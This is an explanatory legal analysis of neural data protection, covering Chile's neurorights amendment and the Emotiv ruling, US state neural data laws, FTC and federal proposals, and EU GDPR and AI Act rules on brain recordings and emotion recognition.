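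### From five rights to one paragraph

The amendment grew out of work that Guido Girardi, a doctor and senator, began in 2019 with Rafael Yuste, the Columbia University neuroscientist who later co-wrote the review of 30 headset companies. In October 2020 Girardi and four other senators proposed changing the constitution to protect mental integrity against advances in neurotechnology, as Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) records.

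According to *Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critical study by the legal scholars Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), the senators originally wanted to add five rights: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. Legislators found it hard to define terms such as "mind" and "thoughts" and eventually dropped the list.

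Chile's amendment, *Ley núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021), adds one paragraph to the constitution's guarantee of life and of physical and mental integrity. The first sentence requires science and technology to serve people and to respect that guarantee. The second leaves it to legislation to set the conditions for using technology on people, and requires that legislation to protect "especially" brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Senate approved the final wording by 39 votes to none, and the lower house approved the proposal in principle by 143 to none, with one abstention.

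The paragraph does not define brain activity, set a rule on consent, list forbidden uses or impose a penalty. It also leaves unclear whether "information" from the brain includes a focus score as well as the EEG data used to calculate it. It has no specific rule on police giving a suspect a P300 test or a mining company having its drivers wear fatigue bands.

### The neuroprotection bill

A companion bill, also introduced in 2020, was meant to supply the missing detail. It would bring neurotechnology under Law 20.120, a 2006 law on human research, require explicit and specific consent before anyone uses neurotechnology on a person, and give Chile's Public Health Institute a role in authorising devices. *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021) lists definitions, prohibitions, limits on consent and duties for the state among the bill's contents.

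The strongest objections to the bill are medical. Belisario and colleagues argue that its definition of neurotechnology is so broad it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients under anaesthetic. A doctor treating a stroke often cannot get explicit consent in time. The bill would also bar brain-computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent, although for some paralysed people an interface may be the only way to express a decision.

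These look more like drafting faults than reasons to have no law. Law 20.120 already allows a legal representative to consent to research for someone who can't, and a revised bill could do the same for treatment, with an exception for emergencies. But nobody seems in a hurry to revise it. In an article accepted in July 2025 and published in 2026, Belisario and colleagues describe the bill as pending and unlikely to revive, because the president had not renewed the request for Congress to give it priority.

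### Girardi's headset

Girardi himself brought the first test of the amendment. He bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headband, from Emotiv's website and received it in March 2022. According to the judgment of the Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), the country's Supreme Court, he had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud and install its software to use the headband, accepting the company's terms each time. He chose the free licence, but only the paid "PRO" licence would have let him export or import his recordings. Emotiv stored everything the headband recorded on its own servers.

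He then filed a protection action, a procedure for people who believe someone is violating their constitutional rights. He argued that Emotiv had exposed him to hacking, surveillance, re-identification, and the sale or reuse of his brain data. He also objected that the company kept brain data for scientific and historical research after users closed their accounts. He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, change its privacy policy for Chilean users, and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so.

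Emotiv's defence had four main parts:

- Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his personal and brain data.
- The dangers he listed were hypothetical and applied to any online service that handles personal data.
- He could have withdrawn his consent or asked for deletion, but never did, and he had not answered the company's emails about it.
- The research data were anonymous, so they counted as statistics and fell outside Chile's data protection law.

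The last argument depends on the difference between pseudonymising and anonymising data. A company pseudonymises a recording when it labels it "user 4182" and keeps the list of names elsewhere, so anyone with both files can reconnect them. Anonymisation means that nobody can link the recording to the person again. Emotiv said it pseudonymised users' data in general and fully anonymised the data it used for research.

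The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Girardi's action in May 2023. Belisario and colleagues call the case a *mise en scène*, a dispute staged to lend legitimacy to the pending bill, and point out that Girardi was a sophisticated buyer who accepted the risk voluntarily. They are probably right that the case was staged, but people often bring test cases to change the law, and Girardi's motive has no bearing on whether Emotiv's terms were lawful. Their argument about voluntary risk would defeat any customer's claim, because every headset customer clicks "accept".

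### What the Supreme Court decided

On 9 August 2023 five Supreme Court judges unanimously overturned that decision. They did not dispute that the research data were anonymous, but found that Emotiv had not first obtained the consent it needed. Law 20.120 requires prior, express and informed consent for scientific research on a human being. The judges held that a company needs this consent before it can use a customer's brain data for research, even if it later anonymizes the data. The customer must give a specific consent that states the purpose of the research, and agreeing to a product's terms does not meet this requirement.

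Without this reasoning, a company could collect EEG to produce a focus score, remove the names, and use the recordings to train a decoder without asking for consent. But the rule covers only scientific research, and the judges did not decide whether developing a commercial product counts as research.

The judges also held that the authorities should examine technology of this kind before allowing its sale and use, because it reaches a part of life that was once entirely private. This conclusion was surprising because the Public Health Institute had told the courts that the Insight needed no authorisation, since it was not a medical device subject to registration, and the health ministry had agreed. Girardi got more support from the customs service, which reported that the headband required an import certificate and that it could find none. Bravo Alliende (2024), in *La deferencia judicial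 a las agencias expertas*, discusses the case as one about how far judges should defer to expert agencies.

The Court found violations of the constitutional rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy. It ordered the Public Health Institute and the customs service to evaluate the Insight and take whatever steps the law required, and it ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headband.

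The Court attributed the violations to the sale of the Insight without all the necessary authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. This is narrower than Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's summary, which says the Court ruled that collecting the data violated mental privacy. The Court did not order Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy or stop sales, and its deletion order covered only Girardi's data. It also did not rule on the charge for exporting recordings, so Girardi won the deletion of his data but no right to a copy.

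The deletion order is also hard to reconcile with Emotiv's defence. If the company had truly anonymised the research copy, it could not have identified Girardi's recordings to delete them. The Court did not address this problem, though the order may have covered only the data still linked to his account.

### How much depended on the amendment

The Court called the new paragraph "a direct mandate of protection". Critics read it as an instruction to legislators, which is closer to its wording because the paragraph provides that "the law" will set the rules. The difference matters because a judge can enforce a right immediately, but an instruction to Congress may have little effect until Congress acts. The table below separates the ruling's new legal basis from its older ones.

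| Part of the ruling | Main legal basis | Did it need the amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| Official evaluation of the headband | The amendment and the older right to mental integrity | Probably |
| Specific consent for research | Law 20.120, on research on human beings | No |
| Violation of privacy | The constitution's existing privacy right | No |
| Missing import certificate | Customs rules | No |
| Deletion of Girardi's recordings | None stated | Probably not |

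Belisario and colleagues argue that the Court should have decided the whole case under the 1999 data protection law, Law 19.628, which already allowed people to have personal data cancelled. The judges would then have had to decide whether brain recordings are personal data and, if so, whether they are sensitive data, which get stronger protection. The Court decided neither question. Consumer law played almost no part in the ruling, except that the judges refused to treat a customer's agreement as consent to research.

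The amendment made the most difference where ordinary health law offered no protection. The health authorities saw no gap because the Insight was not a medical product, but the new paragraph gave the judges a reason to make them examine it again. However, the judges did not identify which law allowed the Public Health Institute to license a non-medical headband, and they did not decide the result of its evaluation.

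### The new data protection law

Chile has since passed a general data protection law that covers many of the same issues. *Ley núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024) rewrites the 1999 law and creates an enforcement agency. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to a Gobierno de Chile guide. In mid-November, Congress approved a postponement to 15 October 2027, partly because the agency was not yet running (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). On 19 November, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the postponement as ready to become law. An earlier version of the postponement would have delayed the law until December 2027 without changing companies' duties (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026).

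The new definition of sensitive data does not mention the brain, three years after the constitution required legislators to give it special protection. It does include health data, biometric data and a person's "human biological profile". An EEG that shows signs of epilepsy should therefore qualify as health data. A lawyer could argue that any raw EEG belongs to the biological profile. A score for focus or mood is harder to fit into these categories, though it would still be personal data if someone could link it to the wearer.

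Several general provisions would have helped Girardi more than the amendment did:

- The law covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile, whether or not they charge for them.
- People can obtain access to their data and request a copy in a commonly used electronic format. No contract can limit these rights, so a company would struggle to defend terms that reserve a user's own recordings for paying customers.
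- A company may not use data for a new purpose unless an exception applies, such as fresh consent or a purpose compatible with the original one. This would restrict the reanalysis of old EEG, although companies will probably argue that many new uses are compatible.
- People can object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, including decisions based on profiles of their health or performance at work. A driver could use this right against a fatigue score, but not if the employer showed that the decision was necessary to perform their contract.

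The new law favours companies on research. Under it, data stop being personal once they are anonymised, as Emotiv argued. A company can also refuse a request for deletion if the processing is necessary for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, the uses that Girardi complained about. The Supreme Court's consent rule may still protect headset users, because it comes from the law on human research and applies before anonymisation. A court will have to decide how the two laws apply together.

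The definition of anonymous data could also become harder to meet over time. Anonymisation has to be irreversible, and the test for whether someone is identifiable covers all the means that someone could reasonably use when the data is processed. If software becomes able to recognise people from their brain rhythms, an EEG file with no name on it could count as personal data again.

### Arguments for and against constitutional protection

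Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that brain data deserves special protection because brain signals reflect unconscious and involuntary activity as well as deliberate thought. A person who hands over an EEG recording may therefore disclose things they do not know about themselves. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste also reason that if the law treats thought as inviolable, it should protect the data from which others can infer thought. In their motion, the senators also argued that a laboratory discovery can spread around the world before a society has considered its effects.

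These arguments support strong rules for brain data, but an ordinary law could contain them. The argument for using the constitution is that it binds future legislators and gives judges something to apply when existing laws don't clearly cover a product. The Emotiv case is an example of such a gap, though the recordings came from a consumer headband, and the Court never examined the headband's ability to reveal private thoughts.

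Belisario and colleagues answer that the amendment is redundant because Chile's constitution already protected privacy, personal data and mental integrity, and other laws covered consent to research and medical treatment. They compare the amendment to claiming that new weapons change the content of the right to life. This is a good argument against inventing a new right, but governments do pass specific laws about weapons. That suggests Chile needed detailed rules, which it still lacks, more than a new constitutional principle.

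They also find the idea of neurorights too vague to guide behaviour, and see the near-unanimous votes as a sign that legislators did not debate it seriously. They repeat the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz's complaint that expertise in neuroscience is not expertise in regulation. The final paragraph avoids some of the vagueness of the original five rights, but only by leaving the difficult definitions to someone else.

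A more practical objection is that the consent rule the Court applied burdens research. It requires a document signed by the participant, the director of the research and the head of the centre where it takes place. Researchers must get consent again whenever the terms change, unless an ethics committee considers the change minor. A hospital can do this for 30 volunteers, but it would be very hard for a company with thousands of customers who signed up online, or for a university that wanted to use those customers' recordings to study epilepsy. The Court did not explain how a business like Emotiv should comply.

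The rule is partly meant to create that difficulty, since companies came to hold so much brain data through easy consent. But a law could require a clear, separate choice about research without demanding three signatures. Belisario and colleagues would prefer technical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and officials adjust the rules as they learn. These are easier to revise than a constitution, but they would give customers less to rely on in court.

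### Measures elsewhere in Latin America

Chile's example has led to more proposals than laws elsewhere. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul approved a similar amendment to its constitution in 2023, according to Szoszkiewicz and Yuste. Legislators in Ecuador, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay had introduced bills by June 2025, but Szoszkiewicz and Yuste list none of them as enacted.

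## Colorado, California and other United States laws on neural data

Most American states that protect neural data have done so by adding a definition of it to privacy laws that already had consent rules and an enforcer, whereas Chile wrote a principle into its constitution and left the detailed rules for later. In July 2026, Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five states with such laws: Colorado and California, which passed theirs in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware became the sixth in September. Few legislators objected. California's bill passed 38–0 in one chamber and 76–0 in the other, according to the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026).

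Most of these laws protect people only as consumers. They give the most protection to someone who buys a headset to use at home, and little to a truck driver whose employer supplies one or a suspect whom the police test.

### How neural data entered Colorado's privacy act

The Colorado Privacy Act, a general law in force since July 2023, gives extra protection to "sensitive data", such as information that reveals someone's religion or health. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added "biological data" to the list. It uses two definitions, slightly shortened here:

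- Neural data is information that comes from measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process or help to process. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.
- Biological data is data from the technological measurement or analysis of a person's body, including its neural activity, that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". A final sentence adds that biological data "includes neural data".

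The definitions fit together badly because headset companies seldom record EEG to identify anyone. The day after the governor signed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported that the law protected brain data only if a company collected it to identify people, not to infer their emotions. The law firm Hunton points out that the definition of neural data contains no such condition. On that reading, all neural data linked to a person is sensitive.

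The broader reading, under which neural data need not meet the identification condition, is probably right, though no court appears to have ruled on it. The definition of biological data already mentions neural activity, so the final sentence would add nothing if neural data also had to meet that condition. The bill's opening declaration lists biological data and neural data separately and attaches the condition only to the first. It also gives health, mental states and emotions as reasons for legislating. The narrower reading has support in ordinary grammar, because a member of a category normally has to meet the category's definition. The Colorado Attorney General's guidance, *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)*, does not settle the question, because its list of sensitive data omits both biological data and neural data.

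The law would protect much less under the narrower reading. A company that lets customers log in with their brainwaves would need consent under the neural data rule, but a company that scores their focus would not. The second company would need consent only if the score fell into another sensitive category, for example by revealing a mental health condition.

### What consent means, and who falls outside the act

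In Colorado, a company may not collect, store, use, share or sell sensitive data without consent. The *Colorado Privacy Act* (2021) defines consent as a clear, affirmative act that shows "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous agreement". Accepting broad terms of use does not qualify, so Girardi's clicks to accept Emotiv's terms would probably not have been enough. Customers can ask for a portable copy of their data, and the first request in any 12 months is free.

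The legislators' own findings, if true, make it hard to see how a customer's consent can be fully informed. They found that users cannot choose which neural information to disclose and are unlikely to understand how much anyone can decode from it, now or later. They also found that neural data always contains information that may link it to an individual, which raises doubts about whether a company could ever take raw EEG outside the act by "de-identifying" it.

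The act also leaves out several groups of people and organisations:

- Smaller companies. The act generally applies to a company that handles the personal data of at least 100,000 Colorado consumers a year, or of 25,000 if it also makes money from selling data. A headset company with 40,000 customers in the state that sells no data would not qualify.
- Employees and job applicants. The definition of "consumer" covers people acting only in an individual or household context, and the act separately exempts employment records.
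- Government bodies. The state, its courts, counties and cities are exempt when they use data lawfully for noncommercial purposes. Police who gave a suspect a P300 test would not need consent under this act.

A 2024 amendment on biometric data narrows the first two gaps. Since July 2025 the act has applied to companies of any size that hold biometric identifiers, though only for that data. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the amendment also limits employers' power to make staff provide biometric data. A biometric identifier is data that someone *could* process to identify a person uniquely. EEG might fit, given the finding that every brain is unique, but this argument is untested and would protect a miner wearing a fatigue band only indirectly.

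### Five state laws compared

The table compares the five earlier laws.

| | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut | Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 | January 2028 |
| Nervous system | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central only | Central only |
| Data inferred from non-neural signals | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
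| Customer's choice | Opt in | Opt out | Opt in | Opt in | Opt in |
| Employees | Mostly excluded | Included | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded |
| Police and other public bodies | Mostly exempt | Outside the law | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt |
| Private lawsuits | No | Only for some data breaches | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000 | About $2,700, or $8,000 if intentional | $2,500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

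Montana is hard to place on some points because its legislators amended a law written for genetic-testing companies.

California's opt-out gives people the weakest default protection. According to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026), customers can tell a business to limit its use of their neural data to what is reasonably necessary for the goods or services they requested. Until a customer does so, the business does not need consent for most uses. The right also applies only if the business uses sensitive data to infer something about the person, so a company that used EEG only to move a cursor would not have to offer it.

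Whether a law covers the peripheral nervous system as well as the central one matters for devices that record muscle signals. A wristband can pick up electrical signals from muscles as the wearer moves a finger, and the Myovox project uses similar signals from facial muscles to read speech. Connecticut and Vermont cover only measurements of the brain or spinal cord, so their definitions exclude these recordings. California's definition might include them, since nerves drive the muscles. Montana includes the peripheral nervous system but excludes "the downstream physical effects of neural activity", such as "motor activity". A device that decoded silently mouthed words from the face could therefore fall outside the laws of Connecticut, Vermont and Montana, even if it worked better than any EEG headset.

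Montana's exclusion of downstream physical effects may go further than its legislators intended. The change in blood oxygen that fMRI measures is arguably such an effect, so a literal reading could exclude the recordings used by the Texas decoder from the law's protection. However, Montana's definition also covers "data associated with neural activity", and a judge would probably try to avoid such an odd result. Wearable caps that use light to measure blood oxygen would raise the same problem.

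### One focus score in several states

Suppose a company uses EEG from a headband worn at home to calculate a customer's focus score, 62 out of 100, and stores the score under her name.

In Connecticut, the score probably counts as neural data, because the definition covers "any information" generated by measuring the central nervous system. The company needs her consent before it processes the score. The score probably counts in California too, because the state excludes only information inferred from non-neural sources, and this score comes from EEG. But the company can calculate and use the score there until she objects, and can continue afterward as far as the focus service reasonably requires. In Colorado, whether the score counts depends on the disputed identification condition.

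A company could argue in any of these states that "neural data" means the recording and not a score calculated from it. The argument is weak where the definition covers information "generated by" measurement, because the score would not exist without the measurement. It is weakest in Vermont, whose general definition of personal data expressly includes derived data. The distinction matters to customers because an employer or insurer would find a score easier to use than hours of raw EEG.

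Now suppose the company calculates the same score of 62 from a webcam that tracks the customer's eyes. The California and Montana definitions expressly exclude this score, and the others do not seem to cover it, because the webcam does not measure the nervous system. Other parts of a privacy law may still apply, but the neural data rule does not, even if the webcam's score is more accurate.

A company's size can also affect which laws apply to it. *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) shows that Connecticut's law applies to businesses that control any sensitive data. Vermont's applies only to businesses that control the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers. A start-up with 2,500 customers in each state, modest revenue and no data sales would have to comply in Connecticut but not in Vermont or California. It would have to comply in Colorado only if EEG counted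 as a biometric identifier.

### Workers and police

If the customer wears the headband for her job, most of these laws do not cover the score. California is the main exception, because its general privacy act has covered employees since 2023. Even there, the right to limit use would not necessarily stop an employer from calculating fatigue levels.

California has since gone further, with the 2026 limits on workplace AI that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data. AB 1883, a bill introduced early that year, was a strict version of such limits. Cooley (2026), in a survey of new bills, reports that it would have prohibited employers from using surveillance tools that incorporate neural data collection or emotion recognition. Workers could have sued, with penalties of up to $500 per employee for each violation. Under such a ban, employers could not rely on consent that workers are afraid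 to refuse. The ban would also prohibit bands that monitor drivers' fatigue, which would be a loss if the bands do prevent crashes.

Illinois legislators took a different approach in SB 2994. As introduced, the bill would have barred employers from requiring neurotechnology as a condition of employment or basing employment decisions on its data, with some exceptions, and restricted health insurers in similar ways. This approach targets harmful decisions directly, but employers can conceal their reasons for a decision more easily than their use of a headset.

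None of the general privacy acts requires police to get a warrant for brain data. The Colorado, Connecticut and Vermont acts exempt public bodies, and California's regulates businesses. The acts also allow companies to comply with legal demands. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 44*, an analysis of a later neural data bill, notes that California's act does not apply where it would restrict a business's ability to comply with other laws. A subpoena or warrant for stored EEG therefore raises the constitutional questions left open after *Chatrie*, and these statutes do little to resolve them.

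The statutes may still protect suspects indirectly. Police cannot obtain a recording from a company that never kept it, or that deleted it at the customer's request before police demanded it. In states that require consent for sharing, a company would also find it harder to justify giving data to police without a legal order, though the exceptions for cooperating with investigations can be broad.

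### Stricter rules in Vermont and Delaware

The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026) requires a company to obtain consent and to show that its processing is reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it collected the data. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) concludes that a company offering a brain-wellness service could not simply reuse its recordings for advertising insights or license them to drug researchers, even with consent to the original collection.

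This protects against the reanalysis of old recordings better than consent alone, but it leaves two gaps. A company might use EEG from a focus app to train an AI model that improves the same app. The act does not address such training, and Cooley thinks a company could credibly argue that it is necessary. A more aggressive company might state at the start that one of its purposes is to license recordings to others, then argue that licensing is necessary for that purpose. If courts accepted this argument, companies could satisfy the second condition largely by writing broad notices.

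Vermont also requires separate consent for selling neural data but, like Colorado, does not count a transfer during a merger or bankruptcy as a sale. That consent requirement would therefore not apply to such a transfer, though the new owner would still need to comply with the rules on use.

A month before that act, Vermont adopted a separate law, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). It recognises rights to mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity, but it contains no duties for companies and no penalties. Cooley reports that legislators removed the binding rules before passing it. The law resembles Chile's amendment but lacks its constitutional force. It leaves further proposals to an advisory council, which must report by 15 January 2027.

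Delaware's amendment, in force from January 2027, covers some uses that the other laws do not. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company needs consent to process neural data and may process it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate. It can sell the data only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for. This nearly bans ordinary trade in brain recordings, because a company rarely needs to sell a customer's EEG to provide a service such as a focus score.

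The amendment also treats an inference as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive category. The state's announcement, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, calls this the most consequential change. A depression score calculated from eye movements could count as sensitive because it reveals a health condition, even if no one measured the brain. A webcam score that measures only focus might not be covered.

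Delaware generally excludes employees from its definition of consumer, but it makes an exception for reports that help another organisation decide about a person's job, insurance or housing. If a headset company sends an employer a report on an applicant's attention, its contract must require the employer to tell the applicant if it rejects her partly because of the report. The employer must also describe the data it relied on and tell her that she can ask for a human review, where this is technically feasible. She can obtain the data from the headset company and correct mistakes. This would help against the kind of hiring use that Yuste fears, but it would not help an employee whose own employer runs the headset and keeps the scores, because no report goes to a third party.

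### Objections from industry and researchers

Technology companies objected mainly to the breadth of the definition of neural data. TechNet, an industry group, opposed California's bill, arguing that including the peripheral nervous system could cover almost any technology that records human behaviour. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1223* also lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opponents. The concern has some merit, because heart rate and sweating depend partly on peripheral nerves, so an ordinary fitness watch could count as a neural device under a loose definition.

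An earlier version of the bill, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1223*, covered nervous-system measurements that "neurotechnology" could process. The final version drops that word and excludes information inferred from non-neural data. The exclusion protects makers of cameras and watches, but it also lets a company avoid the neural data rule by inferring the same mental state with a non-neural sensor.

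Doctors and neurorights campaigners support the exclusion. In June 2025 the American Medical Association's policy-making body opposed extending the definition to data inferred from other biosensors, which it considers a separate category with its own needs. The Neurorights Foundation adds that such data is much less sensitive and that each type of sensor has corporate interests opposed to regulation. Avoiding that opposition is a sensible way to help a bill pass, but the claim about sensitivity is doubtful as a general rule, because a good camera may reveal more about someone's emotions than a noisy EEG headband. Some legal scholars, including Daniel Solove, would regulate harmful inferences and uses of data regardless of which sensor collected it.

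Medical research causes less conflict under the state acts than it did in Chile, because the acts contain broad exemptions. Colorado and Vermont exempt health data covered by HIPAA and research conducted under the federal rules that protect human subjects. A hospital trial of a speech implant would therefore mostly follow medical rules. The exemptions may not cover a headset company's product research on its own customers, since the federal research rules do not apply to every private study. Vermont's second condition could then block a useful study of willing customers, unless the company asked for their data specifically for that purpose.

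Differing definitions also burden companies. In the first six weeks of 2026, legislators in six states introduced nine more neural data bills, according to Cooley's survey. Two Illinois bills would have let individuals sue, one with damages of at least $15,000 for an intentional or reckless violation. As of July, Pluribus News' count of states with neural data laws did not include Illinois, Alabama, New York or Virginia. Private lawsuits would help people whose cases are too small for a state official to pursue, but they would also expose a small headset maker to ruinous claims over a badly worded consent form.

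### Enforcement so far

No state appears to have announced an enforcement action over neural data as of early December 2026. The laws are new, and two of the six have not yet taken effect. Colorado has had the longest to act, a little over two years. Its attorney general began enforcing the state's general privacy act in July 2023, before the act covered neural data, by sending businesses letters that explained their duties. Vermont's early enforcement will also be lenient, because its attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation it can correct until the end of June 2029.

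The absence of cases does not show that companies comply, because customers cannot easily see what happens to a recording after they upload it, and in most of these states they cannot sue to find out. Colorado and Vermont require companies to assess the risks in writing before they process sensitive data. Investigators can ask for these assessments, but an official must first decide that a headset company is worth investigating.

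### What the Federal Trade Commission can already do

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A headset company that promised never to share EEG data and then sold it would be deceiving its customers. Deception is harder to prove if the company made no promise, and most headset companies' policies don't mention selling data.

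The FTC could then argue that the practice is unfair, which requires it to show three things:

1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Hidden reuse of EEG could meet the second condition, because customers cannot avoid a use they don't know about. The first is harder to meet, because the FTC would have to show what harm followed from the sale of a noisy recording that nobody can yet turn into words. A case would be stronger if a company inferred a health condition from the EEG and passed it to an insurer.

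The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule may also apply to some apps that hold health records outside HIPAA. It requires them to tell customers about unauthorised disclosures, including when the company itself shares data without permission. Whether a meditation headband's scores count as health records would depend on the product. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek an order restricting the company's conduct and then fine the company for breaking that order. In April 2025, senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey asked the FTC to investigate how neurotechnology companies handle data, but the agency does not appear to have brought a case about brain recordings.

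### The MIND Act and other national proposals

The same three senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would instruct the FTC to study neural data, consult researchers, companies and other agencies, and publish a report within a year on gaps in the law and possible rules. It would also lead to guidance on how federal agencies buy and use neurotechnology, so it could affect more than consumer products. It would not give consumers new rights or require companies to get consent.

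The study would also cover "other related data", such as eye movements, heart rate patterns and facial expressions that can reveal a mental state. The Neurorights Foundation advises states to leave such data for separate laws, but including them in a study is reasonable because it does not immediately turn every camera into a regulated device. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have received a vote. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

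The privacy group EPIC warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would prevent states from enacting stronger protections. EPIC campaigned for Delaware's amendment, so it has a stake in the dispute. A single national standard would spare a small company from working out whether the same score is neural data in six different states. But a weak standard could also replace Delaware's limits on sale or Vermont's test of necessity before anyone had seen how they work.

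The Uniform Law Commission could reduce the differences between state laws without an act of Congress. Its members, state-appointed lawyers, draft model laws that each legislature can adopt, change or ignore. It has set up a committee on mental privacy, neural data and "cognitive biometrics", a term for bodily signals that reveal mental states. The commission normally debates a draft at two or more annual meetings before approving it, and no finished model law on this subject appears to be available yet. The drafters will have to choose between the narrow definitions that have passed almost unanimously and a broader one that would treat the EEG score and the webcam score alike.

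## European Union rules and United Nations recommendations

The European Union has no specific law on neural data. Companies there have to follow two general laws, one on personal data and one on AI, both written mostly with other technologies in mind. UN bodies have addressed brain recording directly, and their recommendations go further in several respects than the law of any American state. No government has to follow them.

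### When the GDPR treats a brain recording as sensitive

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes an EEG file stored under a customer's name and a focus score calculated from it. A headset company in California must comply if it offers its products to people in the EU.

The GDPR is much stricter about "special categories" of data than about other personal data. A company may process ordinary personal data without consent if, for example, it has a legitimate interest that the customer's interests do not outweigh. It may not process special-category data unless an exception applies, such as the customer's explicit consent. The list of categories does not mention the brain, so a brain recording usually gets the stronger protection only if it counts as health or biometric data.

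Health data must reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. EEG from an epilepsy clinic clearly does, but EEG from a meditation headband is harder to classify because the company may never look for signs of illness in it. The EU's Court of Justice has tended to read the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that the name of a public official's partner can be sensitive, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that this protection does not depend on whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company wanted it. A false sign of depression in someone's EEG could therefore count as health data.

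The broad reading of "health data" must have a limit. Researchers can find signs of Parkinson's disease in voices and typing, so if a possible diagnosis were enough, almost every phone call would be health data. Raw EEG is more likely to qualify than a phone call because doctors already use it for diagnosis. The table gives the most likely classifications, though the Court does not appear to have ruled on a consumer headset.

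| What the company holds | Likely status under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| EEG recorded to diagnose epilepsy | Health data |
| A depression score calculated from EEG | Health data, even if the score is wrong |
| EEG used to log a customer in | Biometric data in a special category |
| Raw EEG from a meditation headband | Disputed, but probably health data if it shows signs of illness |
| A single focus score | Ordinary personal data |
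| A recording that nobody can reasonably link to a person | Outside the GDPR |

The GDPR's wording leaves little doubt that biometric data belong to a special category only when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely. A company that scores a customer's focus therefore does not need explicit consent under the rule on biometric data. It is unclear whether the same condition applies to neural data in Colorado.

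The consent rule protects workers less than customers. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because refusing may have bad consequences for them. An employer who wants drivers to wear fatigue caps would therefore look for another legal basis. If a fatigue level is ordinary personal data, the employer can argue that preventing crashes is a legitimate interest. If months of fatigue levels suggest sleep apnoea, the employer probably needs one of the narrower exceptions for health data, such as occupational medicine.

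The GDPR does not apply to police investigating crimes. A separate directive requires each member state to pass rules for them. It allows police to process special-category data only when strictly necessary and, in most cases, when legislation authorises it. A suspect's consent alone is not enough, but in India, police may give a brain test once a magistrate has recorded that consent.

### The ban on emotion recognition

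Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The prohibition applies both to companies that sell systems for this purpose and to employers and schools that use them. It applies even if the person consents, so employers have no reason to pressure workers to agree. In the Act's preamble, the legislators justified the prohibition on the grounds that such systems are unreliable and that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor.

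European Commission guidelines from 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. EEG can still fall under the ban because the AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. Under the AI Act, the data must come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, but need not identify anyone. The same recording can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but fall outside the GDPR's special category.

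The Commission reads the exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft, and general monitoring of stress does not qualify even if the employer says it is for the staff's benefit. In its guidelines, the Commission also treats systems for detecting burnout or depression at work as prohibited. In the EU, the Chinese managers who reportedly sent "highly emotional" workers home in 2018 would have needed to show that the caps protected someone from injury, and higher profits would not have been a defence.

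The ban does not cover a shop that measures customers' reactions to an advertisement, or detectives who measure a suspect's reactions. It applies only to inferring emotions, so an employer who used a future headset to decode employees' unspoken words would break it only if the system also inferred how they felt. The employer would still have to justify the recording under the GDPR.

### Whether fatigue and attention are emotions

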